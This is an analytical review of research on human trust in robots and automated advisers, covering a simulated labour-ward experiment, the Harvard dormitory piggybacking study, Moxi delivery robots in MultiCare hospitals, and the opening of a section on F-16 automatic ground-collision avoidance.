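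The two errors also have unequal consequences. A nurse who rejects good advice makes her own decision, which may be just as good, but one who accepts bad advice may overload a colleague or send a patient to the wrong ward.

### What the robot's body changed

Earlier experiments gave reason to expect that clinicians would follow the robot more readily than the screen. In those cited by Gombolay and colleagues, people took more advice on puzzles from a robot in the room, and ate less after health advice from a physical robot than after similar advice on video. The clinicians accepted slightly more of both the good and the bad advice from the robot, as they might if a physical adviser is a little harder to refuse. But the differences were only three or four percentage points and could easily be due to chance.

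The researchers put more weight on what happened when the quality of the advice changed. The table shows the total of both kinds of error in each game, calculated from the paper's counts.

| Game | Quality of advice | Errors with screen | Errors with robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Good or bad | 12 of 91 (13%) | 17 of 105 (16%) |
| Second | Same as first | 11 of 117 (9%) | 7 of 103 (7%) |
| Third | Reversed | 18 of 101 (18%) | 14 of 105 (13%) |
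| Fourth | Same as third | 7 of 108 (6%) | 8 of 99 (8%) |

Gombolay and colleagues conclude that the robot's body seemed to help people adjust, because errors after the switch were highest with the screen. The evidence is weak, because a gap as large as 18 errors against 14 would arise by chance more than a third of the time, and each of the four rates behind those totals came from only about six people.

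In the main test, acceptance of the screen's bad advice was significantly higher in the third game than in the second (17.6% against 6.7%), while the rise for the robot was not significant. This doesn't show that the two rises differed. The published p-value of 0.036 is also one-sided, and the usual two-sided test gives about 0.07. In a further test (p = 0.002), the screen's error rate after the switch was the highest of four, but two of the other three rates came from before the switch, so the result may largely reflect the switch itself. Rejections of good advice rose more from the second game to the third with the robot (from 4% to 12.5%) than with the screen (from 12% to 18%).

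The effect of the switch is easier to believe. Across both devices, people made errors about 15% of the time in their first game with each quality of advice and 8% in their second. Practice alone can't explain this, because errors rose again in the third game. The clinicians were apparently learning how good the advice was, and they used what they had learned when it moved from robot to screen or from screen to robot.

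In each game, the advice was either all good or all bad, so a player who noticed two or three poor recommendations could reject the rest with little thought. The experiment shows that clinicians can tell a good adviser from a bad one. It is less clear whether they would catch a single bad recommendation from an adviser that is usually right, as a robot in regular use would probably be.

The clinicians' trust ratings, like their behaviour, changed with the quality of the advice. On a seven-point scale, average trust was 5.17 after good advice and 3.22 after bad. Trust was almost identical for the robot and the screen (4.22 and 4.16), as was the overall error rate. The clinicians liked the robot more, but this evidently didn't lead them to trust it more. They rated it better than the screen on seven of 37 questions, including how sociable it seemed and whether it could be a friend, and rated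 the screen better on none.

The nurses and doctors rated how deceptive, suspicious or secure the system seemed. When the quality of advice changed, their ratings changed less with the robot than with the screen. Gombolay and colleagues welcome this as tolerance of a robot's inevitable mistakes. But suspicion should rise when advice turns bad. If it rises less for a robot, people's trust in the robot is less well calibrated, which could matter in tasks where bad advice is harder to recognise.

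### Three hours on the real ward

After the experiment, the team took a Nao to a working labour ward. The program had received the state of the ward automatically in the simulation, but here the robot had to photograph and read the handwritten whiteboard. In earlier tests its software had recognised about 84% of handwritten names, so people checked its readings. Staff got advice by pressing a button on a laptop and asking a question, such as where to move the patient in a particular room.

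A physician, a resource nurse and a labour nurse asked the robot ten questions over three hours. Seven exchanges succeeded, and three failed because of background noise.

The pilot tested whether the camera, speech recognition and scheduling program could work together on a real ward. It did not test whether the advice was good, whether staff would reject bad advice, or whether patients benefited. Staff in the pilot asked the robot for advice, whereas the robot in the experiment had interrupted people with advice they hadn't asked for. The 90% figures come entirely from the simulation, although Conner-Simons describes the experiments as supporting clinicians "as they made decisions on a labor floor".

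The physician thought the robot could spread work more evenly among the nurses, while the resource nurse and the labour nurse saw it as a way to teach. Teaching new nurses this way is risky because they are the least able to tell when the robot's advice is wrong.

### Expertise, time and advice that people can check

Gombolay and colleagues suggest that expertise kept the clinicians from following the robot too readily. Their experiment had no novices for comparison, so it can't show this directly. The contrast with the people who followed a faulty robot through smoke lends the idea some support, but those people also faced a different task and an apparent emergency.

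Later research on AI advice shown on screens suggests that expertise only partly protects people against bad advice. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

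*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) is the closest recent comparison with the labour-ward experiment. In this study, 59 nurses and nine physicians chose whether to accept or reject AI diagnoses and recommendations for 21 fictional patients. They accepted half of the wrong recommendations and rejected about 16% of the correct ones, although they learned after each case whether the AI had been right.

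Participants trusted the wrong advice less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but often accepted it anyway. In an exploratory analysis, trust dropped more among people with more than ten years' experience. The wrong advice was mixed in with the correct advice, so participants could not simply reject everything. Diagnosis is also further from most nurses' daily work than assigning beds.

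Nurses and nursing students had similar trouble with wrong AI predictions in a study described in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). The 450 students and 12 licensed nurses judged whether patients were heading for an emergency. Accurate predictions improved their performance by 50% to 60%, but the most inaccurate ones worsened it by more than 100%. Marking the relevant patient data hardly helped, even when the data contradicted the prediction.

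The time players had to judge the advice probably explains little of the difference. Players on the simulated ward couldn't answer until the voice had finished, which gave them a short time to think, but they then answered in only about two seconds. They were slightly slower with bad advice (2.4 seconds against 2.0), but not to a statistically significant degree. Severe time pressure might still do harm. The 2026 review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* lists it among the conditions that can make clinicians more likely to accept wrong suggestions.

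A better explanation is that the clinicians could check the advice almost immediately. The simulation showed which rooms were occupied and how busy each nurse was. A radiologist can't check a mammogram rating that quickly, and nobody can look up whether a patient will deteriorate tomorrow. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, also from 2026, reports that people defer to an AI system more when its output is harder to verify. Expertise also makes the scheduling advice easier to check. Anyone can see that a room is occupied, but it takes experience to see that a free nurse will soon be needed elsewhere.

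*Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a study of a home health robot, fits this explanation. The robot's information contradicted a person's memory, which is hard to check. Participants tended to follow the robot, and many were still likely to do so when they suspected a malfunction.

Recent research on physical robots in clinical care has mostly addressed other questions. *Help or Hindrance* (2025) examined how a team's workload was affected when a robotic crash cart, which holds emergency supplies, told the team which drawer to open and when to give a drug. A hidden operator controlled the cart's instructions. In the 2026 study *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement*, intensive-care nurses responding to scenarios welcomed help from robots but opposed handing over clinical decisions. Choudhury and colleagues' results show that nurses with such reservations won't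 necessarily reject a wrong recommendation. A stronger test would repeat the labour-ward experiment with occasional bad recommendations among many good ones, and include student nurses as well as experienced staff.

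## A robot asking students to let it into their dormitory

Unlike the clinicians on the simulated ward, who could check a recommendation against what they saw on the screen, a student who finds an unfamiliar robot at her front door has no way to check why someone sent it, and that is what matters most.

Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017), in *Piggybacking Robots*, studied what students do when a robot asks to be let into their dormitory. Piggybacking means following an authorised person through a secure door with that person's consent. On evenings in March 2016, a hidden operator steered a knee-high wheeled robot at the card-controlled entrances of two Harvard dormitories. Signs at the doors discouraged piggybacking, and less than a week earlier the university's students had received an email warning about thieves who got in that way.

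When someone approached, the robot said, "Hello! Would you let me in?" in a synthetic voice, and added "Please" if they walked on. It got in only if the person held the door or pressed the button for wheelchair users. In some trials it stood inside and asked people to let it out. In others it carried a box of cookies with the name of an invented start-up, Robot Grub, and said it was making a delivery.

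The researchers interviewed people afterwards, and ran after those who had avoided the door. The study had 108 participants in 72 trials, 47 with one person and 25 with groups of two to five. None had agreed beforehand to be in an experiment, so they had no experimenter to please, unlike the Georgia Tech volunteers.

| Robot's appearance | Request | Individuals who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|---|
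| Plain | Let me in | 3 of 16 (19%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| Plain | Let me out | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 1 |
| Delivering cookies | Let me in | 16 of 21 (76%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

### Which differences the numbers support

Three people out of 16 is a small basis for a percentage. Wilson's formula gives a 95% confidence interval that works reasonably well for small samples. With $\hat p = 3/16$, $n = 16$ and $z = 1.96$, it is

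$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}} \approx 0.25 \pm 0.18$$

So the true share of lone students who would let the plain robot in could be anywhere from about 7% to 43%. The next table uses the same method for the differences between conditions, with p-values from Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts.

| Comparison | Difference in points | 95% interval | p |
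|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie robot against plain robot, individuals | 57 | 25 to 75 | 0.0008 |
| Groups against individuals, plain robot | 53 | 17 to 73 | 0.009 |
| Letting out against letting in, individuals | 21 | −12 to 52 | 0.37 |
| Cookie robot against plain robot, groups | 9 | −27 to 38 | 1.0 |

People on their own let the robot in much more often when it carried cookies. When it carried none, groups let it in more often than individuals did. The study's regressions support both findings.

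They had also expected people to be more willing to let the robot out than in, because a robot that is leaving doesn't threaten the building. When this difference was not significant, they concluded that individuals were equally likely to do either. That conclusion is too strong, because the interval includes both no difference and a gap of 50 points. Reliably detecting a true gap of 21 points would take about 70 people in each condition. The uncertainty is unfortunate, because this comparison was the experiment's most direct test of whether students had security in mind.

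### Why groups opened the door

Booth and colleagues suggest that people in groups felt reassured by each other's presence and suppressed their private doubts. But some of the effect may arise because a group needs only one willing person to hold the door. If each person would help 19% of the time, with or without company, a pair would let the robot in 34% of the time ($1 - 0.81^2$), well short of the observed 71%. But if the true rate for individuals is 43%, the top of the interval, a pair would let it in about 68% of the time, which would explain almost all of the effect.

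Being in a group also seems to make a strange robot more fun. Some of the Harvard groups laughed and talked about how cool the robot was. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, saw the same in Sydney, where they staged a delivery robot that had stopped at a puddle on a university campus. Passers-by helped it 29 times, and 17 of those times the helpers were in groups. Group members giggled and cheered it on, and people who had hesitated or walked past sometimes joined in after seeing others do so.

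### Trust in what the robot is for

In Lee and See's terms, the student at the door has to judge the robot's purpose. Its performance is hardly in question, since all it has to do is roll through a doorway. Watching it work well for longer wouldn't help her much, as Bayes' rule shows:

$$\frac{P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{record})}{P(\text{harmless} \mid \text{record})} = \frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{harmless})} \times \frac{P(\text{record} \mid \text{harmful})}{P(\text{record} \mid \text{harmless})}$$

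Suppose one robot in 10,000 at the door has been sent to steal or do damage, and is programmed to behave perfectly until it does. A hundred faultless deliveries are just as likely from this robot as from a harmless one, so after them the risk is still one in 10,000. A good record is more informative about the parcel-sorting robot, because a robot that is bad at sorting can't fake a good record. Models that infer a robot's intentions from its behaviour have the same difficulty when someone has planned the behaviour to mislead.

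A robot's long record is some evidence about the company that runs it, but a good record doesn't rule out that someone else has taken control of the robot. Booth and colleagues cite demonstrations in which researchers seized control of household and surgical robots.

Many students who met the plain robot said they couldn't tell what it was for. Almost everyone interviewed about the cookie robot thought it was delivering cookies, and nobody gave uncertainty about its purpose as a reason for helping or refusing. The students were wrong about the delivery, since the company didn't exist. A box of cookies is very weak evidence of good intentions, because someone planning a theft could buy one too.

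*Security Risks of Social Robots Used to Persuade and Manipulate* (Wolfert, Deschuyteneer and colleagues, 2020) reports much the same result at a badge-controlled door in Ghent, where staff had strict instructions not to let anyone in. Pepper, a humanoid robot, asked passers-by to hold the door. It got in on 8 of 20 encounters, people ignored it on another 8, and four staff members challenged it and refused. When it came back at lunchtime with pizza, staff let it in every time, in about a dozen encounters. Its role as a delivery robot may not fully explain the change, because the pizza also gave Pepper a reason for not opening the door itself, and the staff may have got used to it by then. Still, the two experiments had similar results with different robots, and with employees as well as students.

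Evidence that an impostor can't easily copy would be more useful, such as proof that the building's managers have authorised the robot. One Harvard group did ask, "Do you have swipe?", meaning an access card. The robot just repeated its request, and the group let it in anyway. *In automaton we trust*, a news article from Harvard's engineering school, reports that only one of the 108 participants asked about authorisation.

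### Helping a robot that might be a bomb

In 15 of the 72 trials, someone mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, either in front of it or in the interview. People still helped the robot in 13 of those trials (7 of 8 individuals and 6 of 7 groups), compared with 29 of the other 57. Harvard had received several bomb threats in the previous few years, and the participants did not seem to be joking.

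The evidence that fear of a bomb made people more helpful is poor, and such an effect would be odd. A simple comparison of 13 in 15 with 29 in 57 gives p = 0.02, but the researchers' model, which adjusts for the condition and whether people were alone, gives 0.08. The interviews may also have produced the pattern. According to their description of the method, the researchers asked people who had helped what concerns or hesitations they'd had, and asked people who had refused why they refused. The first question prompts people to list their fears. Elsewhere in the paper, however, the researchers say they asked everyone both questions. In 18 trials people declined the interview, so any fears they had were not counted.

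At least 13 times, people let the robot through even though they had thought of a bomb, perhaps only when someone asked. Booth and colleagues suggest this was diffusion of responsibility, in which each person assumes that somebody else will deal with the problem. That is plausible, since each dormitory had a security guard on duty. But a student may also have thought of a bomb and put the chance at one in a million, in which case holding the door is not so strange.

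### Overtrust, manners or curiosity

Booth and colleagues define overtrust as a belief that the robot will neither deceive people nor put them at risk, but they count every successful entry as an instance of it. People may have let the robot in without holding that belief, as there are at least three other reasons to do so.

Politeness is one possible explanation. People often hold doors for each other, and students may have felt rude shutting out a robot that said please. In 1999, undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts, according to a government report that the researchers cite. The Harvard experiment had no trials in which an unknown person asked to come in, so it doesn't show whether students are more or less careful with robots than with human strangers.

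Another is curiosity. Many students stopped to photograph the robot, and one admitted she let it in only to post the video on Snapchat.

Neither politeness nor curiosity explains why the cookies mattered so much. The robot without cookies asked just as politely and was, if anything, more puzzling, yet lone students mostly left it outside. Students' beliefs about the robot's purpose must have played a part, unless they liked a robot with cookies better. People who reported more trust in autonomous systems were also more likely to help (r = 0.38), although, like the Georgia Tech volunteers, they may have judged their trust by what they had just done.

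The third possibility is that people trusted whoever they thought was behind the robot. At Harvard, those who believed that a person was controlling it were not significantly more likely to help, though they were more likely to talk to it (61% against 33%). A later study found a much bigger effect when the person was visible. In *I Can't Help Myself!* (Liang, Ricci and colleagues, 2025), a robot went around two university buildings asking strangers for directions. When its screen showed the operator's face, 34 of 51 requests succeeded (67%). When it showed only a sound wave and spoke in a robotic voice, 34 of 151 did (23%). The gap is far too large to be due to chance, though the two versions ran on different days. About a quarter of those who helped the robot with a face offered something extra, such as walking with it or opening doors, compared with 3% for the other version. Some people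 were still hostile when they could see the operator, including one who looked straight at the operator and told the "evil robot" to die.

Giving directions is nearly free of risk, so Liang and colleagues measured willingness to help more than trust. In *More Than Trust* (Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues, 2024), the requests were riskier but imaginary. Only 26% of 50 people said they would hand their identity card to an unfamiliar robot, and 38% said they would if a security specialist had deployed it. The researchers also asked people why they would comply, rather than whether they trusted the robot. Some had made up a purpose for it, such as checking that visitors were supposed to be there. Others pointed out that a robot could lie about having a respectable owner.

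Whether people hold the door out of trust, politeness or boredom makes no difference to the building's security, but it does affect which remedy will work. Better information about the robot should help people who have misjudged its purpose, but will do little for someone who knows the risk and doesn't want to be rude.

### When robots ask every day

It is as hard to tell why people refuse to help a robot as why they help one. In Sydney, Yu and colleagues interviewed 21 people who had noticed the stranded robot and left it there. Nine hadn't realised it needed help. Another nine had, but they mostly felt that it was someone else's property or that a professional should deal with it. Likewise, some of the 13 lone students who left the plain robot outside at Harvard may have been minding their own business rather than guarding the building.

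The Sydney robot also got far less help than the one at Harvard. Based on the researchers' counts of foot traffic, roughly 13,000 people passed it during the 15.5 hours of the study, or about 450 for each time someone helped. The robot opened a pair of lenses through which people could read its question, and later versions waved a flag and beeped, but it never asked aloud. The Harvard robot spoke to people who were about to open the door anyway, so its success rates apply to a direct request that takes almost no effort to grant.

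Delivery robots also need people's help, because they can't open doors or press buttons. Axios' *Robots learn to ask humans for help* (2026) reports that Serve Robotics, which has 2,000 robots in 20 cities, has built a talking prototype that asks pedestrians to press the button at a crossing. *Walking with Robots* (2026) describes earlier fieldwork in Tallinn, where passers-by freed delivery robots stuck in snow without being asked, apparently in part because the robots looked cute. *Would You Please Buy Me a Coffee?* (Fallatah, Chun and colleagues, 2020), which studied a robot with no arms, found that how much help a robot gets also depends on local habits.

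Pressing a crossing button for a robot is harmless, and people who do it often are right to stop thinking about it. But a request to hold a locked door sounds the same. Some of the novelty that may have helped the Harvard robot will wear off, but a delivery robot at the door will also look much more plausible than it did in 2016. One solution is to remove the need for passers-by to decide. The delivery company Starship asks pedestrians to press the button for its waiting robots, but in some areas the robots now communicate directly with the traffic lights. A locked door could check a robot's authorisation in the same way, and residents could then assume that any robot asking them to hold it is not allowed inside.

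## Delivery robots in hospital wards

Nurses work with a delivery robot over many shifts, so unlike the students at the dormitory door, they can learn from experience what it does well. They also decide separately for each errand whether to use it. One of the best-documented cases comes from MultiCare, a hospital system in Washington State that introduced a robot called Moxi in 2023 and had stopped using it by the end of 2025.

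### Send the robot or walk

Moxi, a robot from the Texas company Diligent Robotics, is about five feet tall and weighs 300 pounds. It has wheels, one arm and a face of LED lights, and it carries medicines, lab samples and supplies in three locked drawers. The Spokesman-Review's *Deaconess rolls out nurse robots amid staff shortages* describes how it worked at MultiCare's Deaconess Hospital in Spokane in January 2023. A nurse requested a delivery through an app. Moxi drove to a fixed stop, pressing lift buttons with its arm on the way, and announced itself. The nurse then opened a drawer with her staff badge. Moxi never entered patients' rooms. If it had trouble, Diligent's staff in Texas could look through its camera and help.

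Deaconess's chief nurse estimated that such errands take 45 to 75 minutes of a nurse's shift. Each time, the nurse can walk, send Moxi or, in some hospitals, use a pneumatic tube, which blows small canisters through pipes between departments. Sending the robot lets her stay with her patients, but she has to rely on it to get there in time, whereas if she walks, she knows when the item will arrive.

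A nurse relies on Moxi only when she sends for it, so a nurse who forgets that it exists behaves the same way as one who distrusts it.

### What happened at MultiCare

MultiCare (2023) started with four robots at Deaconess in January and added four more at Tacoma General and Mary Bridge Children's Hospital in May. At its peak, it had 14 robots in five hospitals. *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?*, a June 2026 Proof News article, describes what followed, mostly through interviews with nurses.

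Atalia Lapkin, an intensive-care nurse at Good Samaritan Hospital in Puyallup, said that the delivery robot Moxi often got lost, called for help at lift buttons and drove back and forth in front of the lifts without selecting one. Eventually, a person had to go with it. Because it got lost between floors, Lapkin and her colleagues did not use it to send blood samples. If a sample reached the lab too late to be used, they would have to draw blood again from a critically ill patient. Another nurse at the hospital said they used Moxi to send sweets to other floors more than for anything else.

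Good Samaritan dropped the robot in July 2024, and Tacoma General did the same in August 2025. Tacoma General's management wrote to staff that "utilization of the robots was not extensive." *14 Robots Were Supposed to Help Nurses. The Experiment Failed* reports that, according to MultiCare's spokesman, the cost of the programme did not match how much staff used the robots. This financial reason depends on thousands of small decisions by nurses to walk instead of using a robot.

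MultiCare also seems to have paid for robots that stood idle. Nusbaum (2023) reported in *The Hospital Robots among Us* that the price was based on use, which should have limited the loss. But Proof News describes a recurring fee, so part of the cost was probably fixed.

Diligent's chief executive, Andrea Thomaz, replied that MultiCare was an important early partner that had helped the company improve how Moxi uses lifts, and that Diligent had kept engineers on site for a long time. She did not dispute that lifts had been a problem.

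The nurses' account comes from a few people, some of them anonymous, who had other grievances. One said the robots arrived during contract negotiations, when nurses were asking for extra staff to cover their breaks. The nurses' union supports them. In *Saying goodbye to Moxi, the AI-powered robot*, a mock obituary in the union's newsletter, Nodell (2026) writes that Moxi needed an escort between floors and never saved much time. But a nurse had already told Nusbaum in 2023 that the robot was slow, got stuck in doorways and frequently needed a human handler, and Thomaz's reply is consistent with this. Moxi probably did have trouble getting around, though nobody has published how often.

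### When sending the robot is worth it

Suppose walking takes $w$ minutes, while requesting and loading the robot takes $s$. The robot fails on a share $q$ of its trips. Each failure costs $r$ minutes to find the robot and finish the errand, plus $L$, the harm done by a late delivery, expressed in minutes of staff time. Sending the robot is worthwhile when

$$s + q(r + L) < w, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q < \frac{w - s}{r + L}$$

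The table assumes that walking takes 5 minutes, loading the robot takes 1, a rescue takes 10, and a tube delivery takes 1.5 and never fails. These figures are invented for illustration.

| Errand | Alternative | Harm if late (L) | Highest acceptable failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dressings or snacks | Walk | 0 | 40% |
| Routine blood sample | Walk | 30 | 10% |
| Routine blood sample | Tube | 30 | 1.3% |
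| Blood from a critically ill patient | Walk | 400 | 1% |

As in the parcel depot, how reliable a robot needs to be depends on the stakes. A robot that fails on one trip in five would be good enough for dressings but far too unreliable for blood. The Good Samaritan nurses trusted the robot with sweets but not with blood, which roughly matches the formula. Lee and See would call this functional specificity.

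If the nurse has to escort the robot between floors, she spends at least as much time as she would making the delivery herself, however reliable the robot is otherwise. If someone else escorts it, she saves the walk, but the hospital or the manufacturer still pays a person to make the trip.

Whether a hospital has a pneumatic tube system matters almost as much as how urgent its deliveries are. Good Samaritan and Tacoma General both had tubes, and Lapkin said this was why Moxi "didn't make sense". Thomaz answered that tubes carry small, urgent items between fixed points, while Moxi takes bulkier loads and can make several stops. That distinction is fair, but the robot still has fewer errands in a hospital with tubes, and a fleet needs many errands to justify its cost.

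Deaconess had no tube system, so Moxi should have been more useful there than in hospitals with one. It made about 90 deliveries a day in its first months, but MultiCare has not published comparable figures for its other hospitals. Deaconess apparently did not keep the robots either, since Nodell writes that Moxi left MultiCare's hospitals in 2025.

### How much time the robots save

According to MultiCare's own figures, four robots at Deaconess spent 6,162 hours making 9,955 deliveries between 26 January and 15 May 2023, saving staff 4.92 million steps. In *More Than a Helper*, two MultiCare executives, Busick and Jackson, offered the deliveries and steps as evidence of success.

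On average, each delivery replaced 494 steps and took 37 minutes of robot time. At 100 steps a minute, that is about five minutes of walking. In total, the robots replaced roughly 820 hours of walking, or 7.5 hours a day across the whole hospital and 8 minutes for every hour a robot worked.

MultiCare's head of nursing told Nusbaum that Moxi cost less per hour than any of its staff. By this estimate, Moxi would have to cost less than about 13% as much per hour as staff for the walking time it saves to cover its cost. MultiCare kept the price secret, but Serve Robotics, which bought Diligent in January 2026, expects annual revenue of $200,000 to $400,000 from each hospital. At that price, a hospital that saved as much walking time as Deaconess would pay between $74 and $147 for each hour saved.

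The true figure could be lower, because a nurse who stays on the ward avoids queueing at the pharmacy and interrupting patient care. It could be higher, because the estimate leaves out the time staff spend loading the robot, meeting it and freeing it when it gets stuck. The count of steps saved seems to be based on the assumption that someone would otherwise have made every trip on foot, but few nurses would walk to another floor to deliver sweets.

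Other claims are larger and harder to check. *14 Robots Were Supposed to Help Nurses* reports Diligent's claim that its robots have saved staff hundreds of thousands of hours over 1.25 million tasks. That implies at least 200,000 hours, or almost ten minutes per task, twice the Deaconess estimate. In Moscow, a deputy mayor said that delivery robots had saved hospital staff nearly 3,000 hours (Агентство «Москва», *Роботы-доставщики помогают московским врачам уделять больше времени пациентам*). Москва 24's *Роботы выполнили более 4,5 тыс доставок в больницах Москвы* (2026) reports that the robots had made more than 4,500 deliveries by July 2026. If the two figures cover the same period, each delivery saved about 40 minutes. Long trips between hospital buildings might explain that, as might overestimates of the time saved.

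Independent measurements are scarce. *Evaluating Nursing Work Systems and Identifying Barriers for Robotic Technology Integration* (2026) summarises the earlier trials. In 2011, an academic hospital found that TUG, a delivery robot without an arm or a face, shortened several steps between ordering a medicine and delivering it. A later pilot found that Moxi delivered medicines four times faster than staff had, but the figure for staff came from their own anecdotal estimates.

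### Hospitals that still use them

Other hospitals were still adopting delivery robots in 2026. CNN Newsource's *Robot Nurses Are Now on the Job at a Texas Hospital* (2026) reports that Odessa Regional Medical Center had acquired three Moxis by June. Its emergency room director said one had spent the whole day carrying lab specimens, the kind of job that Good Samaritan's nurses refused to give Moxi. Both hospitals may have judged correctly if the newer robots handle lifts better or the route in Odessa is simpler. But Odessa's staff had only just begun using the robots, and the first reports from Deaconess were just as positive.

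A delivery robot seems best suited to frequent trips along one route. PYMNTS's *Robots Give Hospitals More Capacity Without Adding Beds* (2026) describes a medical assistant at a cancer centre in Indiana who used to carry specimens to the lab 10 to 15 times a day. Someone who makes the same trip that often will remember that the robot is there and soon learn whether it arrives on time.

Diligent Robotics says that its Moxi robot works in more than 25 US hospitals, and it began rolling out a second version in 2026. In December, the medical technology company BD (2026) announced that it was exploring pharmacy robots with Diligent. But Serve paid $29 million for Diligent, after investors had put over $100 million into the company.

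It is unclear how many hospitals keep using Moxi after the novelty wears off. Proof News contacted 14 hospitals that had deployed it. Five confirmed that they still used it and nine didn't reply, so the share of the 14 still using it could be anywhere from 36% to 100%. Proof News also cites a researcher who found 19 Reddit users with direct experience of Moxi, all of whom were negative about it. People who are content with a robot at work have less reason to post about it, so these posts are weak evidence of how common such complaints are.

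### The work a robot creates

In *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration at Work*, Tornbjerg Eriksen (2023) observed, interviewed and shadowed service staff who worked with mobile robots in three Danish hospitals. Expectations of the robots were unrealistic, the study found, and the robots increased staff workload. It concludes that hospitals need to decide who is responsible for the robots, adapt their buildings and employ dedicated support staff. The workers and health system differed from MultiCare's, so the findings make it less likely that MultiCare's problems came only from a bad product or a labour dispute.

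Robots can add small tasks to hospital workers' jobs. The roboticist Laurel Riek told Proof News that workers end up charging the robots and freeing them when they get stuck. The count of 9,955 deliveries at Deaconess doesn't show how often people had to rescue the robots. At MultiCare, Diligent's own handlers did some of this work, steering stuck robots with repurposed PlayStation controllers. That much help during a trial can make a robot seem more independent than it is.

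*Evaluating Nursing Work Systems* shows why hospitals are hard places for robots. Its researchers watched nurses at a large New England hospital for 53 hours and listed 78 barriers, such as cluttered units, layouts that differ between units and Wi-Fi that doesn't reach the corners. Often no one was clearly responsible for shared equipment. The emergency department had spent $23,000 tethering cables so that nurses wouldn't take them, and within about two weeks staff had cut many of them loose with surgical shears. The researchers saw few robots in use, so the list is mostly a prediction of what would go wrong. They conclude that robots currently suit background jobs best, which would include most of Moxi's.

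Some of the walking that robots replace is useful. Ross Koppel, a professor of medical informatics, told Proof News that a nurse in a corridor may see a patient struggling or hear someone gasping for breath.

### Willing in the laboratory

Nurses often say they would welcome a delivery robot. In *Nurses’ Evaluation of a Service Robot for Inpatient Care* (Friese, Klebbe and Heimann-Steinert, 2026), 30 people with nursing backgrounds tried one in a Berlin laboratory fitted out as a small ward. In sessions of about 90 minutes, they took turns playing nurse and patient while the robot delivered messages, small items and drinks. Their median intention to use it was 224.5 out of 300, and they rated its usability 20 out of 21.

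The participants had volunteered, and the researchers belonged to the project that developed the robot, both of which may have raised the scores. The laboratory also did not reproduce most of the problems at MultiCare. It had two patient rooms, a nurses' office and a storeroom, but no crowded corridors or lifts. The robot's top speed of 1.4 km/h hardly matters over such short distances, but it would take nearly 11 minutes to travel a 250-metre corridor, compared with 3 for a person walking at 5 km/h. The nurse still had to load the items at the storeroom, so on a real ward the robot might save her only part of the trip.

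Intention to use the robot correlated most strongly with how useful people found it (0.74). If a robot proves less useful on a busy ward, people's intention to use it would probably fall too. Another interview study, *Inpatient Nurses' Anticipatory Perspectives on Assistive Robots*, found that nurses' acceptance depended on conditions such as reliability, fit with their work and value for money. A nurse who supports a robot in an interview but leaves it in the corridor a year later may have kept the same conditions and found that the robot didn't meet them.

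### Good judgement or disuse?

Nurses are sensible not to send urgent blood by a robot that gets lost, especially when the ward has a pneumatic tube. They don't need to know the exact failure rate to decide this. If only one failure in a hundred trips is acceptable, seeing the robot get lost a few times in a month is reason enough to stop using it for urgent blood.

Leaving the robot idle when a ward needs a box of dressings is harder to defend, and some of that idleness was probably disuse. One nurse told Nusbaum that she appreciated what Moxi could do but didn't yet remember to use it, and that her team thought of it only as a last resort when they were very short-staffed. That sounds more like habit than distrust, and a more reliable robot wouldn't have changed it, though a fixed daily run might have.

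Disuse can also persist after a robot improves. If Moxi did become better at using lifts, as Thomaz says, nurses who had given up on it would not have found out, just as people who kept taking the wine glass from the table-clearing robot did not find out whether it could clear the glass itself. Sending sweets was a low-risk way to keep testing the robot, although nobody seems to have recorded whether they arrived.

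Nurses' views on how MultiCare decided to use the robot may also have mattered. Busick and Jackson write that MultiCare held 52 listening sessions with 1,000 nurses, who said they spent too much time on tasks such as fetching supplies. Nodell says that nurses had no voice in the decision. Both accounts can be true if MultiCare asked nurses about their workload but not about whether to use a robot. A nurse who thinks the money should have been spent on staff may be slower to try the robot again after a failure, even for errands it could do well.

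To tell whether staff who avoid the robot are showing good judgement or neglecting a useful tool (disuse), a hospital would need to record how often the robot arrived on time without help and how long the alternative took, for each kind of errand. Neither MultiCare nor Diligent has published such figures.

AHA's *Collaborative Robot Aims to Ease Stress on Nurses* describes a plan by ChristianaCare, a Delaware health system, to connect its Moxi robots to patients' electronic records so that the robots can predict which supplies nurses need. Nurses would no longer have to decide when to send for a robot or remember to do it. But they would then rely on the robot by default, and a nurse who never asked for a delivery may not notice that it is late.

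## Fighter pilots and an automatic system that avoids the ground

An F-16 pilot may fly for years without seeing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) act, whereas a nurse can watch a delivery robot succeed or fail several times a week. When Auto GCAS does act, it takes control of the aircraft, pulls it away from the ground and returns control to the pilot.

The system is meant to stop pilots from flying undamaged aircraft into the ground, which can happen when they are disoriented or distracted, or when a hard turn drains blood from the brain and makes them faint. Fabara (2012), in *Keeping the warfighter safe*, counts 34 such F-16 accidents in the US Air Force between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. Such accidents account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The company developed the system with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory,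 and the Air Force began installing it in F-16s in September 2014.

### How the system decides when to pull up

Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014) describe how the software works in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*. It locates the aircraft on a stored digital map of the terrain, projects its path forward and compares that path with the shape of the ground ahead. If a collision is imminent, the software waits until almost the last moment when it can still avoid the ground. It then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, which makes the pilot feel five times as heavy as usual. The pilot gets control back as soon as the danger has passed.

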